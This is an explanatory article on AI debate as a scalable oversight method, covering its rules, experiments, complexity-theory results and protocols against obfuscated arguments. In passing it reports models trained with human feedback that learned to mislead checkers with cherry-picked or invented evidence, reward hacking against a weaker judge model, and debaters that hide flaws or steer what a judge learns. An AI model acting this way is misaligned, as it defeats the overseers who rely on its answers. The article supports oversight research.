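# AI Debate as a Way to Get Reliable Answers, and the Place of Human Judges and Participants

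## The oversight problem and the rules of the debate game

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems in which two models argue about the answer to a question and a judge decides which of them is right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018), with a human as the judge. The debaters may know far more than the judge, but the hope is that the one with the correct answer can show that it is right to a person who could not have found the answer alone. Later researchers have changed almost every part of this setup, using weaker models as judges, people as debaters, and groups of judges instead of one.

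### Why ratings stop working

Developers commonly refine language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People score or rank a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those scores, and training adjusts the first model towards outputs with high predicted scores. This works as long as the raters can tell good outputs from bad ones. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that when raters cannot do this, training produces models that merely sound truthful. This happens because an answer with an error the rater overlooks scores as highly as a correct one.

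Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured the effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained models to answer questions about long passages and to write short programs, then asked people to check the results, with three minutes per answer and ten per program. After training, people approved the answers 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points more often, depending on the reward model, and the programs 14.3 points more often, though correctness barely changed. The share of wrong outputs that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% in one of the reading set-ups and by 18.3 points for code. The models had learned to cherry-pick or invent supporting evidence, and to write less readable programs that still passed the few simple tests a checker was likely to try. The checkers had little time and the models were small by later standards, so the exact figures may not carry over to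 other settings.

The pattern has since appeared in a larger system that used a model as the rater. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the only judge of its answers. The trained model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. Researchers call it reward hacking when a trained model gains reward while its real performance stalls or declines.

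The rater's job gets harder as tasks become longer and less precisely specified. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that carries out a whole social science research project. The finished paper depends on many small decisions, and nobody thought to write down some of the requirements, such as not computing hundreds of subgroup statistics and then reporting the most surprising one. Even an expert would struggle to check such a paper by reading it.

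Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems on tasks that the supervisor cannot check unaided. In 2016 the term referred to making good use of limited human attention. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, shifted the emphasis to systems that may be better than people at most of the skills a task requires. Limited human attention remains a concern. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human reviewers long before the output exceeds what experts can understand. They also know of no documented case in which a leading AI laboratory uses a scalable oversight protocol in production. The closest example may be in mathematics, where, as Li and colleagues note, large-scale training has relied on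 one model to criticise a proof and another to criticise the criticism.

### The rules of the game

Irving and colleagues motivate debate by considering tasks that are increasingly hard for a person to supervise. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as picking up a block with a robotic gripper, and a model can learn these by imitation. A person could never perform others, such as a robot's backflip, but can recognise when they are done well. In the hardest cases, an answer's flaws are too subtle for the person to notice. A second system could point out a flaw, but its criticism may also be flawed, and so may the reply. Debate continues the exchange until the person can settle the remaining disagreement.

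In its simplest form the game goes as follows.

1. Both debaters receive the same question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may coincide.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge looks at the question, the answers and the statements, and decides which debater has won.
5. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other side's loss, and each debater tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

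The judge's instructions can be as simple as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The two debaters can be copies of one model, which keeps them evenly matched. The debates take place during training. Once the models have learned from enough verdicts, a user needs only the answer from step 2. People don't have time to judge every training debate, so Irving and colleagues suggest training another model to predict human verdicts and judge most of the debates.

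The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, a debater does best by telling the truth as convincingly as it can. Irving and colleagues support the claim with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires, but they leave it to experiments to determine whether the claim holds for human judges and real models.

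Debate experiments differ in how they reward debaters and order their statements. In their 2026 training runs, Kenton and colleagues polled the judge model eight times on each debate and gave each debater its share of the votes as a reward, so if six votes went to the first debater, it received 0.75 and its opponent 0.25. When debaters take turns, the one who hears the other side first can tailor its reply. Simultaneous statements, a remedy listed in the 2018 paper, remove this advantage. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, use them in all three rounds of their debates because earlier work had found that judges could lean towards the second speaker.

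A larger departure from the 2018 rules is that experimenters usually assign one debater the true answer and the other a false one. Under the 2018 rules, each debater chooses its own answer, so neither has to lie. Assigning answers lets experimenters count how often the true answer wins, but it also means that half of the arguments come from a model told to defend something false. A proposer-critic debate avoids assigning answers by having one model give an answer and the other examine it.

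### A dispute that narrows to one pixel

An example in the 2018 paper shows how an argument can narrow until the judge can decide it. Two debaters, Alice and Bob, argue over whether a photograph shows a cat or a dog. They can see the photograph, but the judge cannot. They may say anything, true or false, and may draw rectangles to show the judge which part of the image they mean. Each may also reveal one pixel during the debate, and a revealed pixel is always genuine. The animal is a cat, as Alice says, but Bob claims it is a dog.

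In the first round, Alice draws a small rectangle and says that its centre is the cat's green eye. Bob cannot agree that it is an eye, so he says that the dog is playing in grass and the green is a blade of grass. The judge still cannot tell who is right, but the dispute has narrowed from the whole animal to one green patch. In the second round, Alice draws a thin rectangle around the patch and says that if it were grass, there would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. If Bob insists that there is green at the top, the two now disagree about the colour of a single spot. In the third round, Alice reveals a pixel there that is not green, which leaves Bob without a plausible explanation.

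The judge decided without seeing the photograph. Even a single pixel can keep the players in check, because if Alice states the colour of a spot and Bob knows she is wrong, he can win by revealing that pixel. If he doesn't, he effectively admits that she is right. OpenAI's staff played this game informally with people in all three roles. According to OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the announcement that accompanied the paper, the honest player tended to win, and the staff usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information to give the liar a fair chance, since inventing a detailed lie takes effort.

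A second example, about where to go on holiday, illustrates two rules. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped the debate as soon as they felt sure might have chosen Bali after the second statement or Alaska after the third. The debate should therefore continue until one debater no longer expects to change the judge's mind, even if the judge already feels sure. The second rule is that a debater who changes its line of argument loses. If Alice had responded to Bali by switching to Hawaii, she would have conceded that Alaska was not the best answer. This rule keeps a debate short, because the debate follows a single path through the possible points and counterpoints, but it differs from ordinary discussion, where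 people are supposed to learn from one another.

### The image experiment of 2018

Language models in 2018 could not sustain a debate in words, so Irving and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digit images. They first trained a small image classifier, the judge, to recognise a digit from a few randomly chosen non-black pixels. It named the right digit 59.4% of the time with six pixels and 48.2% of the time with four.

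In the debate version, two players, one honest and one lying, saw the whole image. Each committed to a digit at the start, and they then took turns revealing one non-black pixel at a time until the judge had seen six, or four in the harder version. The judge chose whichever of the two claimed digits fitted the pixels better. OpenAI's announcement describes a game over an image of a 5. The liar claims it is a 6 and reveals pixels along the bottom curve, which the two digits share. The honest player responds with pixels at the top right, where most 6s are blank.

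Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. The judge's task was easier in one respect, because it had two candidates to choose between instead of ten. It was harder in another, because the experimenters played out all nine possible lies for every image and gave the liar the win if any of them succeeded. Much of the gain came from making the liar commit to an answer at the start. When the liar could win with any wrong guess by the judge, and so could adapt its story during the game, accuracy was 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

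The experiment supports only a narrow conclusion. The players were search programs that tried 10,000 continuations before each move, with full access to the judge's responses, so the experiment tested near-perfect play but not whether training could produce it. Players also could not forge evidence. The liars' successes clustered on the digits 8 and 9, probably because players could reveal only non-black pixels, so no player could point to a blank spot where an 8 should have a stroke. This is an early, small example of a dishonest player benefiting from a gap in the rules of evidence.

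### Comparison conditions and the debaters' advantage

A judge's accuracy after a debate means little without a baseline. One baseline is direct answering, in which the judge answers with no debater or adviser. For questions about a text, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, ran direct answering both with and without giving the judge the text. Some experimenters use a similar baseline in which the judge marks a proposed answer right or wrong without hearing any criticism of it, which *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) calls answer-only evaluation. Carro and colleagues instead asked each judge for an answer before and after the debate.

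In consultancy, the more common comparison, a single consultant argues for one answer unopposed, and the judge may ask questions. Michael and colleagues designed it as a worst-case version of RLHF, in which the consultant has an even chance of being told to defend the wrong answer and the judge does not know whether the answer is wrong. They also doubled the consultant's length limits so that the judge received as much argument per round as in a debate.

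If debate beats consultancy, that shows an opponent helps a judge who must listen to somebody unreliable. The harder test is whether debate beats direct answering, which would show that listening is worthwhile at all. Kenton and colleagues (2024) conceded that consultancy is probably a weak baseline, since half of all consultants argue for something false. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) rejects the comparison with consultancy on the ground that a judge's accuracy under consultancy does not measure what matters for alignment.

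Results also depend on why the debaters know better than the judge. With an information gap, the debaters can see a source that the judge cannot. Michael and colleagues, for example, gave their debaters a science-fiction story and showed the judge only short verified quotations. In the digit experiment, the hidden source was the full image. An information gap is easy to create and measure, but it is artificial. The quotations give the judge facts it can be certain of, which many real questions lack. Bowman (2023) also observed in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk on the same project, that a long enough debate would quote the entire story, after which the judge could ignore the debaters.

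With a capability gap, the judge and debaters see the same material, but the debaters are more able. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) formalizes this using κ for capability, where a participant's unaided accuracy rises with κ. The weak condition is that the judge's κ is below that of the more capable adviser, and the strong condition is that it is below that of both. A capability gap is closer to the situation scalable oversight is meant for, but it is harder to establish. Carro and colleagues paired Claude Opus 4.5 as debater with laypeople judging unfamiliar scientific topics, and with weaker models. They inferred that these models were weaker from benchmark rankings, which they acknowledge are a limited measure.

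### Where a person can sit

In the original proposal, the judge is a person who only reads and decides. In the experiments of Michael and colleagues, the judge also wrote comments and questions between the debaters' turns, reported after each round how probable each answer seemed, and chose when to stop. Bowman would also have such a judge stay at 50-50 if neither side has made a full case, even when one debater has plainly argued better.

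People can also be debaters. Michael and colleagues recruited members of New York University's debate team to stand in for future models that argue more skilfully than GPT-4 did in 2023. Finally, a person can belong to a panel, a group of judges who combine their verdicts by voting or discussion. Irving and colleagues suggested a majority vote among several judges as one remedy for people's tendency to stick with what they already believe. Carro and colleagues tested panels and a hybrid deliberation, in which people and models discuss a debate together before the verdict.

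These roles all belong to judged debate, where the debaters compete for the verdict of a judge who is usually less able than they are. In multi-agent debate, several models exchange answers, revise them and settle the result by vote or consensus, with no separate judge. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 141 studies, excluded debates with human participants.

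## Why an honest debater should win, and how little a judge must read

The case for debate rests on the intuition that the side that is right will generally have more and better arguments. As Heckett and Conitzer note in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (2025), people trust this intuition enough to assign one party to argue for a proposal and another to argue against it, when neither had a stake in it before. Theorists of AI debate try to establish when the better arguments would win and how much of them a judge would need to hear.

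### Three premises

Suppose Alice opens with a false answer. Her case must contain a flaw, and Bob points to it. If she defends the flawed part with another false claim, the dispute narrows, as it did over the cat photograph, until the judge can check what is left and rules against her. If she can foresee this, she does better to open with the truth. Irving and colleagues hope that for this reason both debaters will be honest in every Nash equilibrium, meaning every pair of strategies where neither debater would gain by changing only their own.

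The argument rests on three premises:

- An honest debater can find the flaw in a false case and make the verdict turn on it.
- Lying is harder than refuting a lie, so a true objection will outlast the best false answers to it.
- The judge decides the small claim at the end correctly.

Early experiments at OpenAI cast doubt on whether an honest debater can keep a debate focused on a flaw in the opponent's argument. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe debates between people in the second half of 2019. They settled on short physics puzzles, such as what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The debater with the wrong answer would often ignore a question, claim not to understand it, or ask a new one to regain control. Even able and motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate did not reliably choose the right answer.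 Stricter rules can stop some of this evasion. Limits on computing power raise a harder problem, because a debater may know that a long argument is wrong and still be unable to find the faulty step.

The essay *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* restates the premise about lying as "defeaters have defeaters", where a defeater is an explanation of why a proposal or an argument is bad. But a true explanation may not settle the debate if the liar can always find another reply that convinces the judge. After a reader raised this point, the essay's author conceded that no judge could tell honest play from dishonest play if a liar could keep answering forever. The essay also estimates roughly how much harder lying has to be than telling the truth. In its version of the game, a debater gains one point for an apparently decisive refutation and the opponent loses two, so incentives favour honesty if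 even the easiest lies are more than twice as hard as telling the truth.

Predictable human errors threaten the premise that the judge gets small claims right. Even if judges are accurate on average, trained debaters may concentrate their final questions where people err, as *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* points out.

A debate can also go wrong when all three premises hold. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) imagine a debater who must show that a bridge is unsafe and also wants the judge to blame neglected maintenance. Many sound arguments show that the bridge is unsafe, and the debater can pick the ones that hint at poor maintenance. In their mathematical model, a debater reports a probability in every round and shifts each report slightly to signal something about a hidden matter. Each shift is too small for the opponent to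 challenge and hardly changes the debater's chance of winning, but the signal accumulates over the rounds. The judge reaches the correct verdict, but the debater has also chosen part of what the judge learns. They propose letting the opponent challenge a persistent drift across many rounds, which makes more work for the judge.

### How a short debate can settle a large question

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) models part of the honesty argument mathematically. In the simplest version of the model, the world is a list of numerical features, and the answer to the question depends on some of them. In each of N rounds, each debater reveals one feature, and the judge draws the correct conclusions from everything revealed. If the answer depends on at most N features, optimal play leads to the truth, because an honest debater can reveal all of them alone.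 If there are fewer rounds than relevant features, the verdict can be badly wrong.

Suppose the question is whether an odd number of a hundred fair coins landed heads. A judge who learns how ninety-nine of them landed knows no more about the answer than before.

The debaters could settle the same question quickly if they could make claims about coins that the judge never sees. Alice says that the total is odd, with an odd number of heads among the first fifty coins and an even number among the rest. If the total is even, at least one of her claims about the halves is false, and Bob says which. Alice divides that half in two and makes a claim about each part. After seven divisions the dispute concerns a single coin, and the judge looks at it. One coin is enough because Alice had to commit to claims about all the others, and Bob had every reason to object where she was wrong. In an interview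 on the podcast AXRP (2021), Beth Barnes described the general case as one debater having a tree of claims in its head and the other walking down the tree to look for a flawed leaf.

### From checking a proof to judging a game

Complexity theory studies how the work of solving a problem grows as the questions get longer, so it offers a way to measure which problems debate can solve. Computer scientists treat an algorithm as feasible, at least in principle, if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or the cube. Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with an arbitrary polynomial-time algorithm, H, and gave the debaters unlimited computing power.

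H can answer the questions in a class called P without help. If Alice may submit one statement for H to check, H can answer the questions in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, even if they are hard to find. A very large sudoku is an example, since a completed grid is easy to check. Many questions seem to have no proof short enough for H to check. To prove that a move in the board game Go wins, Alice would have to give her reply to every move Bob might make, then her reply to each of his next moves, and so on through more positions than she could ever write down.

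With a second debater, a judge does not have to check every possible reply to a claim. Suppose Alice states x, Bob answers with y, and the judge H reads both and decides. Alice can be sure of winning only if some x makes H decide for her whatever y Bob chooses. H needs to read only the y that Bob gives, because if any y refuted Alice, Bob would have chosen it. Each further exchange adds another condition of the form "there is a move such that for every reply", which enlarges the class of problems that debate can decide.

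| Statements H reads | Condition for the answer "yes" to question q | Class |
|---|---|---|
| None | H accepts q | P |
| One | There is an x such that H accepts (q, x) | NP |
| Two | There is an x such that for every y, H accepts (q, x, y) | Σ₂P |
| A number that grows polynomially with q | There is an x₀ such that for every x₁ there is an x₂, and so on, such that H accepts | PSPACE |

PSPACE is the set of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP, and computer scientists widely believe it is much larger. For any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge with which optimal debate gives the right answer. The mathematics predates AI debate; Li and colleagues find the idea of all-powerful players convincing a polynomial-time judge in 1981 work on alternating Turing machines, theoretical computers that alternate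 between "there is" and "for every".

Such a debate can, for example, count the prime numbers below 2¹⁰⁰. The range holds about 10³⁰ numbers, but the debaters can treat them like the coins. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half, Bob says which half she has wrong, and they repeat this on that half. After a hundred halvings, the judge tests whether the one remaining number is prime. Before that, the judge only has to add and subtract.

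The same method can check a long simulation. Alice states where it stands halfway through, and Bob chooses which half to dispute. This version works only if each step has a single possible outcome. If chance is involved, Alice could choose a series of outcomes that are each plausible but almost impossible together. Irving and colleagues left that problem open in 2018. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains a later protocol in which Alice states a probability at each uncertain step. The debaters then draw the outcome jointly, so that neither controls it, and Bob may challenge any probability he thinks is wrong.

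### Cross-examination

A PSPACE debate can still produce a long transcript that a person would have to read. Cross-examination reduces the reading, although Barnes and colleagues introduced it to deal with ambiguity. In their debates, when an honest debater attacked a claim, the opponent could reinterpret the claim to suit its case. The researchers therefore let a debater question a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate, which has no access to what came later. A dishonest debater must then either settle every detail of its story in advance, which leaves the flaw in place for the honest debater to find, or improvise and risk having its copies contradict one another.

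People can only approximate such copies, but language models make them easy to produce. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) suggests querying the same model without the earlier messages of the debate. In theory, cross-examination extends the problems debate can solve from PSPACE to NEXP, a larger class of problems whose solutions may be exponentially long.

In a simpler form of cross-examination, Alice writes out her entire computation, Bob points to one step, and the judge checks only that step. Like the copies, the written record prevents Alice from changing her answer to suit Bob's objection.

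### Debate Query Complexity

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) used this form to work out how little a judge can read and still decide correctly. They represent a yes-or-no question as a function f that takes n bits of input and returns 1 for yes or 0 for no. The Debate Query Complexity of f, or DQC(f), is the smallest number of bits a judge must inspect for the honest debater to be able to force the right verdict against any opponent. Bits of the input and the transcript both count, but the debate can be as long as the debaters like.

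Their basic bound concerns circuits. A circuit computes f through a network of gates, each of which takes two bits and returns one. An AND gate, for example, returns 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. If a circuit with s gates computes f, then

DQC(f) ≤ log₂(s) + 3.

The proof is itself a debate, over a circuit that everyone knows:

1. Alice, who argues that the answer is 0, writes down the output of every gate.
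2. Bob, who argues that the answer is 1, names one gate. He looks for a gate whose output does not follow from its inputs, or names the final gate if Alice has written 1 there.
3. The judge reads Bob's choice, Alice's value for that gate and the values of its two inputs. Bob wins if the value does not follow from the inputs, or if he chose the final gate and its value is 1. Otherwise Alice wins.

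A circuit with three gates shows why a lying debater loses. The first gate is the AND of two bits that are both 1, so it returns 1. The second is the OR of 0 and 1, which returns 1 because at least one input is 1. The third is the AND of the first two gates' outputs, so the correct answer is 1. Suppose Alice lies and says the answer is 0. She then has to write 0 for the third gate. If she writes 1 for the first two, Bob points to the third, because 1 AND 1 is not 0. If she writes 0 for the second to make the third consistent, Bob points to the second. At least one of the values she writes will always be wrong for its gate's inputs, because correct steps from the true input lead to the true answer. If Alice is honest, every value is right, and she wins whichever gate Bob chooses.

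Suppose the circuit has 2²⁰ gates, or 1,048,576. Bob needs 20 bits to name one of them. The judge reads those 20 bits plus one bit for the gate's output and two for its inputs, for a total of 23. For a circuit with 2³⁰ gates, about a thousand times as many, the judge would read 33 bits.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues then applied cross-examination to the judge's own work. In a PSPACE debate, the judge runs a polynomial-time computation on the transcript. Alice can write out that computation too, and Bob can point to a step in it. If the computation needs a circuit of m gates, the judge reads at most log₂(m) + 3 bits. Since m is polynomial in n, this is O(log n), meaning at most a constant multiple of log n.

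The converse also holds. A judge who reads only O(log n) bits can look at only polynomially many places in the input and transcript across all possible debates. A debate of polynomial length is therefore enough, and a table of polynomial size can list where the judge looks next and what the judge decides. The problems with a DQC of O(log n) are thus exactly those in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with a polynomial-size piece of advice, such as this table, for each input length.

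A judge could hardly read less. The value of each bit determines which of two places the judge reads next, so there are fewer than 2ᵏ places that a judge who reads k bits could possibly look. If the answer depends on all n bits of the input, the judge must therefore read at least log₂ n of them. Choosing places at random and accepting an error rate of up to one in three would save at most about three bits.

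As Drucker recounts in *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates*, Condon, Feigenbaum, Lund and Shor proved in 1995 that a judge who uses a little randomness can settle every PSPACE problem by reading only a constant number of bits of a debate, however long the question is. That number excludes what the judge reads of the question itself, which may be all of it, whereas DQC includes it.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that a judge needs only around 20 queries for a question of a million bits, however complex the problem. This leaves out the constant factor. The logarithm of a million is about 20, but if judging the debate takes a circuit of n³ gates, the bound is about 63 bits, which is still very little reading for a question that long.

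### What the theorems assume

The debaters in these theorems have unlimited computing power and play optimally. Alice can fill in a million gates without error, and Bob always finds a faulty gate if there is one. Any real system would play only near the equilibrium. Irving and colleagues hope debaters would be honest there too, but admit that this is far from a solid argument, and they offer their complexity results only as analogies. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' open problems include debaters with limited computing power and judges whose inner workings the debaters cannot inspect, such as large language models.

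The theorems also assume that the judge is right about the final step. This is a safe assumption for a circuit, where the final step is one line of a truth table and everyone agrees on what counts as correct, but a much stronger one when the final step calls for human judgement.

The judge also has to accept whatever nobody has challenged. A judge who reads 23 bits learns almost nothing directly about the other million gates, and trusts them only because Bob would have gained by objecting. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* calls this strange behaviour to ask of a person, and expects people to weigh each claim on its merits instead. Barnes and colleagues had to write the assumption into their rules. They told the judge, if no objection remained in dispute, to assume that there were no obvious objections the judge would have accepted to the other claims.

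### Why a few questions can still be hard

DQC counts the bits a judge reads but doesn't measure how hard they are to judge. Many theoretical papers represent human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers any question in a single step. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the example of a researcher who asks a model to combine the existing studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn, leaving out any with clear methodological flaws. For each study, the model predicts whether a human expert would exclude it. A second model points to one prediction it considers wrong, and an expert settles only that one.

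The theory counts this as a single query, even though the expert may have to read an entire trial, look for weaknesses and decide whether they are "clear". The study is also unlikely to be typical. If every prediction is right, a debater who still wants to win will choose the study that the expert is most likely to misjudge.

The final step may also involve ideas the judge doesn't know. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate over a proof thousands of pages long. Alice says that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729, and Bob replies that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem and a definition. Because Alice has called this the first mistake, she can't later claim an earlier one. The debate may narrow to whether three statements that both debaters accept imply that a certain mathematical object is unique. A judge who doesn't know what the object is can still see that the conclusion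 follows. But Irving and colleagues doubt that people check such inferences well, and worry that a debater could slip in a statement that only looks logical.

A comment on *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* says that debate has two requirements. There must be a way to break the question into smaller ones so that a person can check each step, assuming the answers below it are correct, and the debaters must be able to find that breakdown. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* argues that a human-checkable version of a model's computation should exist in principle, because human judgement is itself a computation. But that version could be far too long to write out. A model may answer quickly with a shortcut it learned from its training data, while a justification that people could follow might be as long as the data. The debaters would then have to divide the problem into parts without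 working through all of them, and an honest debater might know that one part was wrong without knowing which.

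## Arguments too tangled to refute, and rules that exclude them

By 2020, Barnes and Christiano had tightened the rules of their debates between people. Each debater stated a set of claims, the opponent could object to any of them, and the debate continued on one disputed claim. These rules dealt with evasion, but Barnes and Christiano report in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find. They called a false argument obfuscated if neither debater could find its flaw with feasible effort. As far as they could tell, a debater could construct one for every physics question they were using. The safety argument in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) depends on solving this problem, among other conditions.

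### How a false argument hides its flaw

The dishonest debater looks for a sub-claim that would support the false answer, that an honest debater might well make, and that has about an even chance of being true. The debater asserts the sub-claim and says that the answer follows from it, then defends both assertions by repeating the process.

Barnes and Christiano give a version in formal logic. Suppose Alice has to defend a false claim F. She picks a statement A that neither debater can settle and asserts that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of these assertions is false. If A is true, the second is false, because a true statement cannot imply a false one. If A is false, the first is false and the second counts as true, because a false statement implies anything. Alice then splits each assertion in two using another unsettled statement. Exactly one of the four resulting claims is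 false, and each is equally likely to be the false one.

After ten rounds of splitting there are 1,024 claims and still only one flaw. Bob knows that F is false, but as far as he can tell, each claim has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of being wrong. If he has to pick one for the judge to check, he will almost certainly pick a true one and lose. A judge who checked fifty claims at random would find the flaw in fewer than one debate in twenty.

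To the judge, a debate over a tangled argument looks very much like an honest debate about a complicated subject. In both cases, one debater says the argument is sound, the other says there must be a mistake somewhere, and the steps the judge checks hold up. In the physics debates, judges often needed to be at least 99% sure about a small claim to side with an honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask.

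A judge who distrusts long arguments in which every step has to be right may also distrust honest arguments, which can have the same structure. Barnes and Christiano wrote out two honest arguments for comparison, and each had about 30 claims with less than half of the argument expanded. A reader suggested that the honest debater could start a new debate about whether the opponent's argument was suspicious. Barnes replied that an expert's reasons for suspicion may come from having solved many similar problems, and a layperson cannot check that experience step by step.

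Factoring is a cleaner but less realistic example. Computers can quickly test whether a large number is prime without finding its factors. Suppose Alice claims that a number is prime when it is the product of two large secret primes. She divides the smaller numbers into intervals and says that none of them contains a factor. Bob can run the test and be confident that she is wrong, but to say which interval contains a factor he would have to factor the number, and RSA encryption depends on that being infeasible. Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would defeat a real debate, because Bob could explain to the judge that finding factors is much harder than testing for them, while the physics arguments had no similar feature that a debater could point out.

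The results about PSPACE and NEXP avoid the problem by giving the debaters unlimited computing power. For debaters limited to polynomial time, Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust only answers to problems in a smaller class, MA, whose proofs a randomised polynomial-time algorithm can check. More informally, they thought an argument was trustworthy if it was short enough for a debater to find a single flaw, or robust enough that only many flaws could make it wrong. They doubted that either kind of argument could justify many important decisions. Later protocols have tried to use both kinds as much as possible.

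### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, which first appeared in 2023, relies on arguments that a debater can check in full. The debate starts with a question and a procedure for answering it, with some steps that need human judgement. A researcher can write the procedure in ordinary language, or Alice can propose one and justify it. As in the simpler form of cross-examination, Alice then writes out every step, and the judge checks only the one that Bob disputes.

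Alice leaves no part of her argument to be expanded later, so Bob can check it line by line and find any flaw. If the procedure takes T steps, the honest debater's work grows as T log T, only slightly faster than the work of carrying out the procedure. The honest debater wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is. The protocol is called "doubly efficient" because both the honest debater and the judge can do their part with a reasonable amount of work.

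People disagree, so a second version of the protocol uses probabilities. In the review of caffeine studies, Alice might leave out a study and predict that three quarters of experts would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, raters look at that study, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to three quarters. In this version, an honest debater wins at least 60% of the time, and repeating the debate raises that rate.

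This version works well only if small errors in the predictions have a small effect on the final answer. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* measures this effect with a number K. If no prediction is off by more than a small amount δ, the probability that the final answer is "yes" changes by less than K times δ. K is small for a population's average opinion but large for whether an odd number of people said yes, because a single mistake reverses that answer. The number of human judgements needed grows with the square of K and does not depend on the length of the argument. Even so, with the figures in the published proof, K = 1 requires about 20 million ratings of the disputed step, though a tighter analysis could presumably reduce this.

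The main restriction is that someone must write the whole argument in steps that people could judge. For a large piece of software, that would mean documentation explaining why every part works and answering every plausible criticism in advance. Barnes and Christiano also noted that anyone who can check every step hardly needs a debate. A model trained to imitate human judges could read the whole proof instead. Debate still has the advantage that real people decide the disputed step.

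*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explores keeping the argument short by letting Bob test whether Alice can answer the kind of question she claims to have answered. In the factoring example, Bob could multiply two primes he has chosen and ask a fresh copy of Alice which interval contains a factor. He knows the answer, so he can expose her if she says none does. But Bob needs test problems that Alice cannot tell from the real ones and that he already knows how to solve. For some problems built on cryptographic functions, producing even one solved example is infeasible.

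### Estimating where the flaw might be

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate in which Bob doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, only says how likely each one is to be true, and Alice has to show that his estimates are wrong. The debate starts from a question, a rule for combining the answers to q sub-claims into an answer to the larger claim, and a limit, ρ, on how fragile an argument may be.

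1. Alice answers the question, and Bob states the probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice breaks the claim into sub-claims and says whether Bob's probability for the claim was too high, too low or about right.
3. Bob assigns probabilities to the sub-claims. If these imply a different probability for the claim from the one he gave before, Alice gains if she named the direction of the error and loses if she named the opposite one.
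4. Alice chooses one sub-claim, and the debate continues on it in the same way.
5. At the last level, a human judgement takes the place of Bob's new probabilities.

The debate is zero-sum, and the stakes grow by a factor of ρ each round, so an honest Alice recovers her earlier losses when Bob's error is exposed.

Suppose Alice makes 100 sub-claims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 99% chance of being true. To earn much, Alice would have to choose a sub-claim on which Bob is badly wrong. But whichever she chooses is almost certainly true, in which case he is off by only one percentage point. If she hides the flaw among another hundred sub-claims in the next round, his error shrinks to at most one hundredth of a percentage point. She therefore gains almost nothing, even if Bob never finds the flaw.

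This would also let Bob defeat honest arguments by casting a little doubt on everything, so the protocol guarantees success only for stable arguments. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong whenever each of its sub-claims has at most an ε chance of being wrong. If Alice is honest, has a stable argument, and knows the answers to all its sub-claims, she can expect a positive reward whatever Bob does. If she lies, Bob can hold her reward down even when her argument is unstable. The protocol may therefore reject a true answer when the argument for it is unstable.

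Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that Bob needs computing power comparable to Alice's, but only if each claim has few sub-claims. The computation he needs includes a factor of 2³𐞥, where q is the number of sub-claims per claim. This factor is 64 for two sub-claims and about a billion for ten. The theorem establishes that a suitable strategy for Bob exists, but training would have to find it. The proof constructs the strategy by repeatedly correcting Bob's probabilities wherever Alice could tell them from the truth, which requires knowing the truth.

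The first version of the theorem, from June 2025, defined stability in a way that made the main proof fail. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and corrected the error, and the July 2026 version uses the definition given here.

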